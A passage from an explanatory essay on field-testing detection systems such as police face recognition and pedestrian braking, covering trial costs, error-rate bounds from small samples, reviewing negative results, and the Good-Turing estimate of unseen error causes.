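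Field trials most often neglect the last row of the table. Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li compared police trials of face recognition in London, Wales, Berlin and Nice. According to Computer Weekly's *Police facial recognition trials show little evidence of benefits*, they found that the trials neither produced clear evidence of benefits nor took account of the wider effects on people. The London trials mainly measured whether the system led to arrests. The number of arrests does not include the harm to people whom officers stop after a wrong alert.

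### What the test costs, and what it can miss

Suppose each trial takes two minutes, including positioning the person or poster and recording the result. Four groups of 300 trials then take 40 hours per site, and ten sites take 400 hours. Lowering the upper limit from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the time by ten.

Developers can save effort by running more trials in the group where an error does the most harm and fewer in the others. For a gate that could close on someone, that group is people whose faces aren't visible. For a burglar alarm, it may be posters that would set off the alarm and send a guard out every night. At later sites, 50 trials per group are enough to detect a large change but not to rule out rare errors, because the true error rate could still be as high as about 6% even if no errors occur in 50 trials.

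Engineers test emergency braking with dummies because testing with people is too dangerous. A dummy is itself a proxy, with the shape of a person and often the radar reflection of one. If a car brakes for every dummy, engineers learn that it responds to those features, but they still need evidence that real pedestrians in dark coats or wheelchairs have the same features.

The list of conditions will also be incomplete. A developer can look for missing ones by running the detector at the site for a few weeks before anyone relies on its results, while people review a random sample of them. The sample has to include negative results as well as positive ones. Western Australia's police plan to review incorrect alerts, which can reveal false positives but not the people on the watchlist whom the program failed to recognize. If a detector gives 3,000 negative results a day and a reviewer checks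 300 of them and finds no person, up to 1% of the negatives, or 30 a day, may still be misses.

The reviewed errors also allow an estimate of how much the list still lacks. The statistician I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, showed that the chance that the next observation belongs to a kind not seen before is roughly

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

If reviewers trace 200 errors to their causes, and 12 of those causes appear only once, about 6% of future errors will come from causes the reviewers have not seen. This estimate assumes that conditions at the site stay the same. If a cinema later opens across the street, its film posters may cause most of the detector's errors.
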